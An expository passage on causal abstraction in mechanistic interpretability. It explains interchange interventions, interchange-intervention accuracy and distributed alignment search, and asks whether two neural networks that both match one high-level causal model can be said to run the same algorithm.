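# Judging two neural networks equivalent because both match one high-level causal model

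## What does it mean for a neural network to match a high-level causal model?

A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, transforms that list layer by layer, and takes its output from the last layer. Anyone with access to the network can read all of these numbers, but the numbers alone give little idea of the procedure the network carries out. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to describe such procedures in terms a person can follow, and causal abstraction is one of the field's main frameworks. In this framework, a researcher writes a small symbolic algorithm, changes an intermediate value inside it, makes the corresponding change inside the network, and checks whether the two give the same output. If the outputs agree for every such change, the algorithm is a correct high-level description of the network.

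Researchers can use the same test to compare networks. Two networks that learned the same task may differ in size and will almost certainly differ in their weights, but a researcher can test both against one algorithm. Whether high scores for both justify concluding that they run the same algorithm depends on how the test works, particularly on how the researcher decides which part of a network corresponds to which part of the algorithm, and on how many failures a "match" may contain.

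### Causal models and interventions

The usual small example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and the answer is True if the statements $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3 = x_4$ have the same truth value. So (a,a,b,b) gets True because both pairs are equal, (a,b,c,d) gets True because neither is, and (a,b,c,c) gets False. Psychologists used the task to test people and animals long before anyone gave it to a neural network, because it requires judging a relation between relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, that pigeons have not, and that some researchers took it to require a symbolic architecture that neural networks lack.

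One obvious algorithm for the task computes two intermediate values and compares them:

$$Y_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad Y_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad Z = [Y_1 = Y_2]$$

Square brackets here mean "True if the statement inside holds, otherwise False". Written this way, the algorithm is a causal model, which we call A. A causal model is a set of variables, each computed by a fixed function of others, and one can intervene on it by setting a variable's value. Intervening on $Y_1$ replaces its function with a constant, so the objects $x_1$ and $x_2$ no longer affect $Y_1$, and everything downstream of $Y_1$ is computed using the new value. A neural network is also a causal model, with neurons as its variables and functions fixed by its weights, so the two can be compared.

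An interchange intervention runs the model on a base input while setting one internal variable to the value it takes on a source input. For example, the base could be (a,a,b,b) and the source (a,b,c,c), with the intervention on $Y_1$, the "left pair equal" variable. Without the intervention, $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and the output are all True on the base. $Y_1$ is False on the source, so the intervention sets it to False on the base. The right-hand pair is still (b,b), so $Y_2$ stays True, and $Z = [\text{False} = \text{True}]$ is False. The base input has not changed, and its correct answer is still True. The False output is A's prediction of what happens when the left-pair comparison comes out the other way and everything else stays the same.

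Because the network has no variable labelled $Y_1$, a researcher has to propose that some part of its hidden state, the vector of activations at some layer, plays that role. To test the proposal, the researcher runs the network on (a,b,c,c) and saves the values of that part. The researcher then runs the network on (a,a,b,b) up to the same layer, replaces only that part with the saved values, and runs the remaining layers. If the proposal is right, the output must flip from True to False.

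This pair of inputs is a fairly weak test because the source's own answer is also False, so copying the entire hidden state would produce False too. The source (a,b,c,d) provides a stronger test. Base and source both yield True when run normally, but A predicts False after the swap, since the left pair now counts as unequal and the right pair as equal. Copying the whole hidden state, or a part that already holds the final answer, would leave the output at True. Because one pair of inputs provides little evidence, researchers run the test on many.

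### Exact abstraction

Abstraction is the relation in which a high-level model predicts the effect of every matched intervention on a lower-level system. To write this as an equation, let $\tau$ be the function that translates a state of the network N into values of A's variables, and let $\omega$ translate an intervention on N into the corresponding intervention on A. Then A is an exact abstraction of N if, for every input $x$ and every matched intervention $i$,

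$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = A_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

On the left, we intervene on the network and then abstract, expressing the result in A's terms. On the right, we abstract first and then intervene on A. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe these as two routes from the low level to the high level that must give the same result. In the worked case, the left-hand route inserts the source's activations, finishes the run and reads off the output. The right-hand route sets $Y_1$ to False and computes False. The match is not exact if the two routes give different results for even one pair.

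When the domain is small enough, a researcher can check every case. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) does this with three shapes as the objects, which gives 81 possible inputs. There are then 6,561 base–source pairs for swapping a single variable, and 531,441 combinations when the two variables take their values from two different sources. The paper sets the network's weights by hand so that A abstracts the network exactly, and the paper's code confirms this. When a network learned its weights from data and its objects are arbitrary vectors, nobody can enumerate the cases, so the researcher has to sample them.

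### Groups of neurons and rotated directions

The simplest way to pair a network with a causal model is to give each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap. Beckers and Halpern call this relation constructive abstraction. A hand-built network in the 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues is a clear example. Two neurons in its first hidden layer compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero exactly when $x_1 = x_2$, so together they represent $Y_1$, and a second pair of neurons represents $Y_2$ in the same way.

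Networks that learn from data rarely come out like this. A single neuron usually contributes to several things at once, and a single concept is spread over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the trouble with a network of two hidden neurons that computes the logical AND of two bits, $p$ and $q$. Its neurons hold the two bits after a rotation by 20 degrees:

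$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

The network outputs True if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. Suppose a researcher pairs $p$ with the neuron $h_1$. With $(0,1)$ as the base and $(1,1)$ as the source, swapping $p$ gives the algorithm $p = 1$ and $q = 1$, so it predicts True. In the network, $h_1$ takes the source's value of 0.60 and $h_2$ keeps the base's value of 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs False and the match fails.

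If we rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees before swapping, its first coordinate is $p$ and its second is $q$. We then copy the first coordinate from the source and rotate forward again, which gives exactly the hidden state that the input $(1,1)$ produces. The sum is 1.88 and the output is True. Every swap succeeds under this rotation. The network does store each bit separately, but along directions that run diagonally across its neurons.

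The rotation in this example is an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a network's hidden state so that parts of it can be paired with the variables of the causal model. The map must be invertible so that the researcher can recover an ordinary hidden state after the swap without losing information. The map class is the set of maps the researcher may choose from. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual options, from the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are, through rotations and the wider family of invertible linear maps, to non-linear maps, which can be flexible enough to make a match meaningless. Most published work uses linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces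 of their hidden states, but also points to growing evidence of exceptions.

Saying that a network matches A means that there is an alignment map in a given class under which A abstracts the network at a given layer. If two networks both match A, their alignment maps need not be related.

### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Exact abstraction is all or nothing, and networks trained on realistic tasks almost never achieve it. Researchers therefore report the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts, the interchange-intervention accuracy or IIA. For a variable $Y$ and a collection $D$ of base–source pairs $(b, s)$,

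$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\, N_{Y \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{Y \leftarrow s}(b) \,\big]$$

Here $A_{Y \leftarrow s}(b)$ is A's output on the base after $Y$ takes its value from the source, $N_{Y \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output after the matching swap in its hidden state, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. In the AND network, with $p$ matched to the raw neuron $h_1$, the pair above is the only one of the 16 possible pairs that fails, so the IIA is 15/16, or about 0.94. With the rotation, the IIA is 1.00.

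The score depends on which pairs are in $D$. If the base and source have the same value of $Y_1$ in most pairs, then most swaps should not change the output, and the network passes those even if the chosen part of its hidden state has no effect on the output. *Causal Abstraction* points out that IIA reduces to ordinary task accuracy when the source is always identical to the base.

An IIA below 1 means that the abstraction is approximate, so A usually but not always predicts the effect of a matched intervention. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), an earlier paper by Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern, used the largest discrepancy over all interventions, so one bad failure determines the score. IIA is an average, so a rare failure lowers it only slightly, but it is also less informative. A score of 0.95 means that one swap in twenty goes wrong, but doesn't show whether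 the failures are random or all occur on one kind of input.

A network can solve its task perfectly and still have a low IIA. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for hierarchical equality on binary inputs that has two intermediate variables. The first, $D_1$, records whether $x_1 = x_2$. The second, $D_2$, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$. The circuit is right on all 16 inputs, so its task accuracy is 1.00. Pairing $D_1$ with A's variable $Y_1$ seems natural, since the two always hold the same value. But swapping $D_1$ never changes the circuit's output, because the output doesn't depend on $D_1$. If the inputs are uniformly random bits, the source and the base differ on $Y_1$ half the time. In each of those cases the swap changes A's output but not the circuit's, so the circuit's IIA for $Y_1$ is 0.50.

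In this circuit, a probe (a classifier trained to read a variable off the hidden state) would find "left pair equal" in $D_1$ without a single error. That would show that the information is present, but information can be present without affecting the output. An intervention tests whether it has an effect. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) make this argument about probes in general in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*.

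Even this failure depends on which class of maps is allowed. The pair $(D_1, D_2)$ can be invertibly re-described as $(D_1, [D_1 = D_2])$, whose second entry always equals $[x_3 = x_4]$. Under this re-description, the circuit matches A exactly, and a swap of $Y_1$ now changes $D_2$ as well as $D_1$. The authors worry that permissive maps leave it unclear whether the circuit "really" computes the two comparisons and combines them, and the answer is not obviously yes.

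### How distributed alignment search finds a rotation

A person can guess the right rotation for two hidden neurons, but has to search for it when there are sixteen or several thousand. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns an alignment map, usually a rotation, by gradient descent on interchange interventions.

1. The researcher trains the network on its task and then freezes its weights. The researcher also picks a layer and fixes the subspace size, which is the number $k$ of rotated coordinates that each variable of the causal model gets. Gradient descent does not choose these settings, so in practice one tries several.
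2. The researcher generates training examples. Each consists of a base, one or more sources, a choice of which variable to swap, and a label. The label is the output that A gives after the same swap, so it often differs from the correct answer for the base.
3. For each example, DAS computes the hidden states $h_b$ and $h_s$ of base and source, rotates both with the current matrix $R$, copies the $k$ chosen coordinates from source to base, and rotates back:

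$$h' = R^{-1}\big((I - P)\,R\,h_b + P\,R\,h_s\big)$$

The matrix $P$ keeps the $k$ chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. The remaining layers then run on $h'$.
4. The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output probabilities and the label from A, which is large when the network gives that label a low probability. Gradient descent adjusts only $R$ to reduce the loss.
5. The researcher measures IIA on base–source pairs not used in training, to check that the rotation also works on new examples.

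For the hierarchical equality task, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a feed-forward network with three hidden layers until it made no errors, even on objects absent from its training data. They fitted rotations on 640,000 examples and set aside 19,200 for testing. The table gives IIA for A, with both equality variables included. The top two rows pair variables with neurons, and the bottom row uses a DAS rotation of a 16-neuron layer, with the largest subspace size they tried for that layer.

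| Pairing | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best neuron groups from a brute-force search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neuron axes closest to a learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Learned rotation | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The labels are balanced, so guessing would score 0.50. A researcher who looked only at groups of neurons would have concluded that this network does not run A. With a rotation, the first layer matches A perfectly. By the third layer, no rotation that DAS found does better than chance, plausibly because the network has already merged the two comparisons into one answer. The scores are for training examples, and each DAS figure is the best of three runs, but neither seems to be a serious problem. A rotation of 16 dimensions has only 120 free parameters, far too few to memorise 640,000 examples, and one successful run is enough to support the claim that a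 good rotation exists.

The experiment also tested alternative causal models. One stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparisons to the last step. It solves the task as well as A does, but its IIA never rose above 0.55 in any layer, so the test can distinguish between algorithms that agree on every input. Another computes only the left-hand comparison as an intermediate value, and its IIA reached 0.99 in the first layer. This is unsurprising because it is a coarser version of A, but it means that more than one causal model can score highly.

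Hierarchical equality is a toy problem for small networks. Much of the work on language models instead uses the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which is to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went out; John gave a drink to" with the other name, Mary. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues used this task to test alignment maps on the Pythia family of language models.

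### Where the ideas came from

The theory began without reference to neural networks. In 2017, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a condition, exact transformation, for when one causal model is a faithful summary of another. Beckers and Halpern objected that it was too permissive because it could relate models that most people would regard as significantly different. They gave a series of stricter definitions, ending with constructive abstraction. In one of their examples, a political analyst groups 99 voters into three blocs.

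Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied this to neural networks in 2021 with a three-stage procedure: write down a causal model, search for parts of the network that might correspond to its variables, and test each candidate by interchange intervention. Their demonstration already involved two networks and one causal model, on a hard set of inferences between sentences with several quantifiers. A network built on the language model BERT got 88% of the test items right, and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, got 46%. When they tested both networks against simplified versions of the algorithm that had generated the correct answers, the BERT network partially matched and the LSTM did not match at all.

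That procedure still searched through candidate groups of neurons by brute force. DAS removed both this search and the restriction to separate groups, and it is still used. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues ran it on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

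## How are two networks compared through one shared causal model?

To compare two networks, a researcher tests each against the same causal model A and checks whether both scores reach a chosen threshold. If they do, the researcher concludes that the networks run the same algorithm, A. The two tests share A and the test inputs, but much else can differ.

| Step | Same for both networks | May differ between them |
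|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the causal model | A and the variables to swap | Nothing |
| 2. Choose where to look, and with what maps | The map class | Layer and subspace size |
| 3. Fit an alignment map to each network | The training labels, which come from A | The map |
| 4. Measure IIA on new inputs | The base and source inputs, and A's predictions | The networks' outputs |
| 5. Compare the scores with a threshold | The threshold | The scores, provided both pass |

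### The running example

This example uses two invented networks, N1 and N2, with invented scores. Each has learned the hierarchical equality task, and A is the same algorithm as before. The researcher picks a layer of N1 and fits a rotation there, then does the same for N2 without using anything from the first fit. For the test, the researcher draws 1,000 interchange interventions.

One of the 1,000 might be the earlier swap of $Y_1$ from (a,b,c,d) into (a,a,b,b), for which A predicts False. The researcher makes this swap in each network, using that network's own layer and rotation, and notes whether the output is False. Over the whole set, N1 agrees with A on 930 interventions and N2 on 910. The threshold is 0.90, and both networks pass:

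$$\min\big(\mathrm{IIA}(N_1, A),\ \mathrm{IIA}(N_2, A)\big) = \min(0.93,\ 0.91) = 0.91 \ge 0.90$$

The verdict is that N1 and N2 both match A and therefore run the same algorithm. Whether the first claim justifies the second is left open for now. The test never directly compares the outputs of N1 and N2, so measuring how often they agree would require a separate count.

### What the researcher has to choose

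How much a match shows depends on the choice of A. A causal model with no intermediate variables, only an input and the right answer, matches every network that solves the task. If N1 and N2 both matched it, we would learn nothing beyond their accuracy. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a trade-off between how faithful a hypothesis is and how strong it is, because each extra piece of internal structure could be wrong. The paper studies GPT-2 small, an early language model, on arithmetic and Boolean logic. Its causal models use intermediate variables on some inputs and none on others, and it measures strength by the number of inputs explained with intermediate variables. If A uses them on only a few inputs, high scores for both networks are weak evidence that they share internal structure.

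The layer must be allowed to differ between the networks, since they may have different depths and may compute $Y_1$ at different points. In practice, researchers search for the layer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tried every layer of several language models at a few positions in the text and reported the best layer. They used 16 coordinates for one variable in every model, and for another variable they used as many coordinates as half the model's hidden width. These choices seem reasonable, but searching a network with more layers gives more chances to find a high score.

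The map class should be the same for both networks, because a wider class makes the test easier to pass. If the researcher allowed only rotations for N1 but any invertible function for N2, the two scores would measure different things. The effect of a wider class can be large. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition built on MIB, methods that used non-linear functions in training did substantially better at locating causal variables.

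Keeping the inputs the same for both networks is difficult. MIB fixes which source goes with which base, but it drops any example on which the language model under test gives a wrong answer to the base or to a source. On a set of easy school science questions, Gemma-2 answers 79% correctly and Llama-3.1 answers 93%. The filter therefore removes at least a fifth of the examples for Gemma and fewer for Llama, so the two IIAs are computed on overlapping but different sets. The filter is reasonable because a causal model that always gets the task right cannot predict a network's mistakes. For comparing networks, though, it would be better to keep only the examples that both get right.

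### Why go through a causal model

The method is useful because the networks need to share only a task. There is no obvious way to pair the neurons in a layer of 128 with those in a layer of 4,096, and even two networks of the same size can store the same information along different directions. Because each network has its own alignment map to A, the researcher never has to translate between the networks. The method also works across architectures. For example, it can compare a recurrent network, which updates one hidden state as it processes a sequence, with a transformer, which can use information from every earlier position.

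From a successful match with the causal model A, the researcher also learns what steps the networks are supposed to share, and can use them to make and test predictions. A numerical similarity score between two sets of activations might be high without indicating what procedure produced them.

Using a shared causal model also takes less work than comparing every pair of networks directly. Nine networks form 36 pairs, but a researcher who compares each network with A has to fit only nine sets of maps, and can add a tenth network later without refitting the maps for the others.

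### Several algorithms on one network

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), an early study of a large language model, used the same scores to compare several candidate algorithms for one network. The network was Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions. Alpaca was told to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts and no otherwise, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote four causal models that all solve the task perfectly and fitted rotations for each, using a version of DAS that also learns the subspace size.

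| Causal model | What it computes on the way | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

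Wu and colleagues claim that Alpaca solves the problem by implementing a causal model with two true-or-false variables, the boundary checks. They make this claim about only one network, and they allow that even a model with a perfect score might not be the only correct abstraction. Their two best models illustrate this, since both score well and the first is a coarser version of the second.

They also judged IIA against Alpaca's task accuracy of 0.85 rather than a fixed threshold. The two-boundary model would have failed the 0.90 rule from the running example. That model's best IIA was 0.88 on examples that Alpaca answered correctly and 0.71 on those that Alpaca answered wrongly. So two networks could use the same mechanism and still get different IIAs if one makes more mistakes for unrelated reasons.

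One of their checks would be worth copying in any cross-network comparison. They ran the same search on a LLaMA network with random weights, which cannot do the task, and found alignments with an IIA of up to 0.69, close to the 0.66 from always predicting the most frequent answer. When they kept the fitted map and changed the instructions or the surrounding text, the random network's IIA fell to zero. Alpaca's IIA stayed high, and a map fitted with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. A good score on new examples of the same kind is therefore weaker evidence than a good score on a slightly changed task.

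### Counting in recurrent networks and transformers

In the study closest to the N1 and N2 procedure, *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained networks to count. Each network read between 1 and 20 "demonstration" symbols and then a trigger symbol, after which it had to produce the same number of "response" symbols and stop. They used two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, and small two-layer transformers. They trained five copies for most conditions and analysed only networks with over 99% accuracy. The accuracy cutoff avoids a problem in the 2021 comparison by Geiger and colleagues, whose LSTM had not learned its task.

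Three causal models were in play:

- **Up-Down** keeps one variable, Count, which goes up by one for each demonstration symbol and down by one for each response. A second variable, Phase, records whether the trigger has appeared. The program stops when Count returns to zero.
- **Up-Up** keeps two counters, one for demonstrations and one for responses, and stops when they are equal.
- **Context-distributed** keeps no running total. At every step it looks back over the whole sequence, gives each demonstration symbol the value 1 and each response the value −1, and adds them up.

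Suppose the base sequence has had three demonstrations and one response, so its Count is 2 and two responses remain. The source has had two demonstrations and one response, so its Count is 1. If the source's Count replaces the base's, Up-Down predicts one more response and then a stop. Grant and colleagues counted a trial as correct only if the network produced the entire remaining sequence correctly, which is much less likely to happen by luck than one correct true-or-false answer. The table shows their IIAs for rotations on the version of the task with three different demonstration symbols and a separate response symbol. A dash marks pairings they give no score for.

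| Network | Count (Up-Down) | Demonstration counter (Up-Up) | Value of each symbol (context-distributed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.95 | 0.48 | – |
| LSTM | 0.99 | 0.54 | – |
| Transformer without position information | 0.11 | – | 0.88 |
| Transformer with position information | 0.13 | – | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.90, the GRU and the LSTM match Up-Down and neither transformer does. Grant and colleagues similarly conclude that the GRUs and LSTMs use a solution consistent with Up-Down, and that the transformers learned a very different one. They therefore infer a shared algorithm from high scores on two architectures, although "consistent with" is a more careful phrase than "the same as".

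Besides the low scores, two results support the claim that the transformers use a different mechanism from the GRUs and LSTMs. First, replacing a transformer's entire first-layer state at the latest position with one from another sequence left its behavior unchanged in 96% of trials. A network that kept its running count in that state would have miscounted. Second, a proof shows that a transformer needs another layer for each update of a running total, so a two-layer transformer cannot count to 20 this way. The only other evidence that the GRUs and LSTMs share a mechanism is a plot of one GRU's hidden states, which move one way along a line during the demonstrations and back along a parallel line during the responses.

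After a small change to the task, the result of the comparison depended on which maps were allowed. When the demonstration and response symbols were identical, the GRUs' IIA for Count was 0.37 with a rotation, while the LSTMs still reached 0.96. A researcher who allowed only rotations would conclude that the GRUs and LSTMs run different algorithms, but allowing any invertible linear map would reverse that conclusion, because both then reach 0.99. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the algorithms are the same. They say that Count can be recovered from these GRUs and used to control them, but they do not conclude that the GRUs have a distinct Count variable in the way the earlier ones did. A plot of one GRU's states supports their caution. The states move in the same direction in both phases, at a speed in the response phase that depends on how many symbols there were to match, which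 doesn't look like counting down.

Linear maps also raised Up-Up's scores to between 0.92 and 0.99 for every counter in every recurrent network, so two different programs now pass. Up-Down's Count is the difference between Up-Up's two counters, which makes this result less surprising. A fourth program, which adjusts its step size to the number of symbols, scored lower. It reached 0.72 on a GRU from the first version of the task and 0.89 on one from the second, just below a threshold of 0.90.

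GRUs of many widths could solve the first version of the task, but wider ones tended to have a higher IIA for Count. Grant and colleagues suggest that extra dimensions make it easier for two variables to lie at right angles, which a rotation requires. If so, a small network could fail an IIA threshold that a large one passes, even if both run the same algorithm.

### Language models that share a causal model

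Mueller and colleagues applied one causal model to three language models whose sizes differ by a factor of 16. The questions are multiple choice and trivially easy, such as being told that a box is brown and then having to pick the letter next to "brown" from four options. In the causal model, the network first works out the position of the right answer, a number from 1 to 4, and then looks up the letter at that position. If the right answer is fourth in the base and second in the source, swapping the position variable should make the network give the letter that stands second in the base's own list. The scores for this variable, at the best layer, are:

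| What the researcher swaps | Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) | Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A selection of single neurons | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| The whole hidden state | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

With DAS, all three would match at a threshold of 0.90. With single neurons, only Qwen would. The data set is small, at around 100 examples, so one shouldn't read much into the gap between 0.91 and 0.90. On the science questions, the same causal model with DAS scored 0.88 for Gemma and 0.84 for Llama, so the pair that match on coloured boxes would not match on science. (A carry-the-one variable for addition did far worse in both.)

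Mueller and colleagues report generally strong evidence for the multiple-choice causal model as an abstraction of these networks. But they built the benchmark to rank methods, and they use the scores to conclude that DAS is the best method they tried. They don't conclude from the three high scores that the networks share one algorithm.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, take a step of this kind across nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They studied how a language model answers "What does Tim love?" after reading a list of who loves what, and they chose inputs so that a single swap would distinguish several hypotheses. In the base input, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the source input, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea,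 and the question is about Ann. After the swap, a network that uses position to look up the answer should output "jam", because Ann is second in the source and jam is second in the base. A network that uses the name should output "ale", and one that carries a direct pointer to the answer should output "pie". If the swap has no effect, the output stays "tea".

Earlier work on short lists had found strong evidence for lookup by position. With 20 entries, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position explained only about 20% of the smallest Gemma model's behaviour in the middle of the list. They report a consistent mixture of all three mechanisms across the families and sizes, and a causal model that combines them predicts the networks' output probabilities with 95% agreement. Unlike the method used for N1 and N2, theirs swapped the whole hidden state at one position in the text, at a layer chosen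 for each model, without fitting a rotation. It also compared output probabilities, whereas IIA compares single answers. They ran all ten of their tasks on only two of the nine models, and two tasks on the rest. Still, a researcher who had tested all nine models only on lists of two or three entries could easily have concluded that they share an algorithm, lookup by position, that fails to describe any of them on longer lists.

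## If both networks match the model exactly, what do they have in common?

In the running example, the invented networks N1 and N2 agreed with A on 93% and 91% of the interventions. Suppose instead that the researcher tests every possible intervention rather than a sample, that both networks agree with A on all of them, and that nobody objects to the alignment maps. Even this result, the best the method can give, guarantees only that the two networks respond alike to every intervention that A describes. They may still compute A's variables in different ways and differ in the parts that A leaves out.

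### What an exact match guarantees

Take any base $b$, any source $s$ and either of A's variables, written $Y$. Each network's output after the swap equals A's output, so the two networks' outputs equal each other:

$$N_{1,\,Y \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{Y \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{2,\,Y \leftarrow s}(b)$$

The swap itself may still differ between the networks, for example by changing four coordinates in N1 and ten in N2. When the source and base are identical, the swap changes nothing, so the networks must also give the same answer on every ordinary input. This agreement is guaranteed only if both networks match the model exactly. With scores of 0.93 and 0.91, their answers may differ on any swap where either network fails to match the model.

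An exact match is stronger evidence than identical answers. The earlier circuit with $D_1$ and $D_2$ gets every input right but, under the obvious pairing, fails half of the swaps. If N1 and N2 match A exactly, each has one part of its hidden state that the later layers use as the left-pair comparison and another that they use as the right-pair comparison. A researcher who reverses one of these comparisons in either network can predict from A alone what that network will do.

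### What an exact match leaves open

A defines $Y_1$ as $[x_1 = x_2]$ but doesn't specify how to make the comparison. Suppose the objects are three shapes with the codes 1, 2 and 3. N1 might subtract one code from the other and check whether the result is zero, while N2 might have memorised the answers for the nine possible pairs. Both get the right value of $Y_1$ on all 81 inputs, so both can match A on all 6,561 base–source pairs. The exact match on three shapes therefore doesn't show that if the researcher adds a fourth, N1 will probably still compare correctly, whereas N2 will have no stored answer for the new pairs.

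Some interventions on the networks have no counterpart in A. If N1 stores $Y_1$ in two neurons, as the hand-built network described earlier does, a researcher can swap just one of them. A has no variable for half of $Y_1$, so it makes no prediction, and the two networks may respond differently.

The same goes for coordinates that the alignment map pairs with no variable. N2 might use some of them to record which shapes were in the input. As long as the record doesn't affect the equality answer, IIA stays at 1.00, even if N2 uses the record for another task. IIA also counts only the final answer, so one network could give True a probability near 1 where the other gives it barely more than False.

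### Some shared model always exists

So far, the researcher has chosen A before testing. A weaker claim is that *some* causal model matches both N1 and N2. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, prove that this claim is almost trivial. Their Theorem E.1 concerns two networks that give the same outputs on a task, each represented by a circuit, which here means a causal model with real-valued variables that reproduces the network's output.

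The theorem first shows that the two circuits have a common abstraction. The proof keeps only the input $U$ and the output $Z$:

$$Z = h(U)$$

Here $h$ is the function from inputs to answers. The alignment leaves out every hidden variable, so it allows interventions only on the input and the output. Both networks compute the same $h$, so both abstract to this model.

There is also always a lower-level system that N1 and N2 are both abstractions of, however little they resemble each other. One can build it as a larger network that runs N1 and N2 side by side and averages their outputs.

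The theorem's final claim is that the two circuits are relabellings of each other if each has at least one idle variable, meaning that no intervention on it affects the output. The proof encodes all the other hidden values of one circuit in the idle variable of the other, using the fact that lists of $n$ real numbers can be paired one-to-one with lists of $m$ real numbers for any $n$ and $m$. When $n$ and $m$ differ, such a pairing can't be continuous, and it wouldn't help anyone understand a network. But the definition of a relabelling doesn't exclude it, and Sun and Toneva conclude that one has to restrict which alignments count.

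Without a stated level of detail, "N1 and N2 run the same algorithm" means no more than "N1 and N2 give the same answers". A verdict of equivalence has to specify the causal model and the inputs, as in "N1 and N2 both match A, with variables $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, on objects drawn from these three shapes". Sun and Toneva call the things they compare "interpretations" instead of "algorithms", because each is tied to a chosen set of variables and people usually think of an algorithm as independent of any such choice.

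### How much detail should the model have?

The more a causal model leaves out, the wider the variety of networks that can match it. At one extreme, the causal model could be the first network itself, with only one permitted alignment. A second network would then match only if it had exactly the same weights. The input–output model is the other extreme, since any network that gives the right answers matches it.

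Sun and Toneva measure this variety with a quantity they call interpretive compression. They take all the networks of a given architecture that match a causal model A under a class of alignments, and find the largest distance between any two of them:

$$\kappa = \sup_{F,\,F'} d(F, F')$$

$F$ and $F'$ range over the matching networks, and $d$ measures how much their internal values differ on the task. If $\kappa$ is large, two networks can match A exactly and still have very different internal values.

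Their test task shows how a verdict changes with the level. A network reads ten numbers and decides whether they are the numbers 1 to 10 in some order. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs for this, including the following:

- **Sort and add:** sort the list in descending order, add each number's position to it, and check that all the results are equal.
- **Sort and alternate:** sort the list and check that odd and even numbers alternate.
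- **Count:** replace each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, and look for duplicates.

All of these programs are equivalent if the causal model contains only the list and the answer. If it also has a variable for the list sorted in either direction, the two sorting programs are still equivalent to each other, but the counting program isn't equivalent to them. Adding a variable for "number plus position" distinguishes the two sorting programs too. None of these verdicts is wrong, but a researcher who reported one without the causal model's level of detail would leave out most of the information.

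Even with the program fixed, the networks can vary a lot. For each program, Sun and Toneva trained 100 transformers to match it under interchange interventions, with between 2 and 6 layers and embedding widths from 32 to 2,048. (They used these networks to calibrate Congruity, their measure for comparing networks without a causal model.)

### One network can match several algorithms

Specifying A fixes the level of detail, but a network that matches A may also match a different model at the same level. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this non-identifiability. The term comes from statistics, where a statistical model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. They call two explanations incompatible if both explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but propose different algorithms or place the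 same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is True when exactly one of two input bits is 1. The network is small enough to search exhaustively, and they did so from two directions.

Méloux and colleagues ran two searches. In one, they started from a formula for XOR, tried every way of assigning its intermediate steps to groups of neurons, and kept the assignments with an IIA of exactly 1. They tried only two formulas and found 159 such assignments, with some for each. In the other search, they started from the network and found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR on their own. The neurons in each subnetwork could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 readings.

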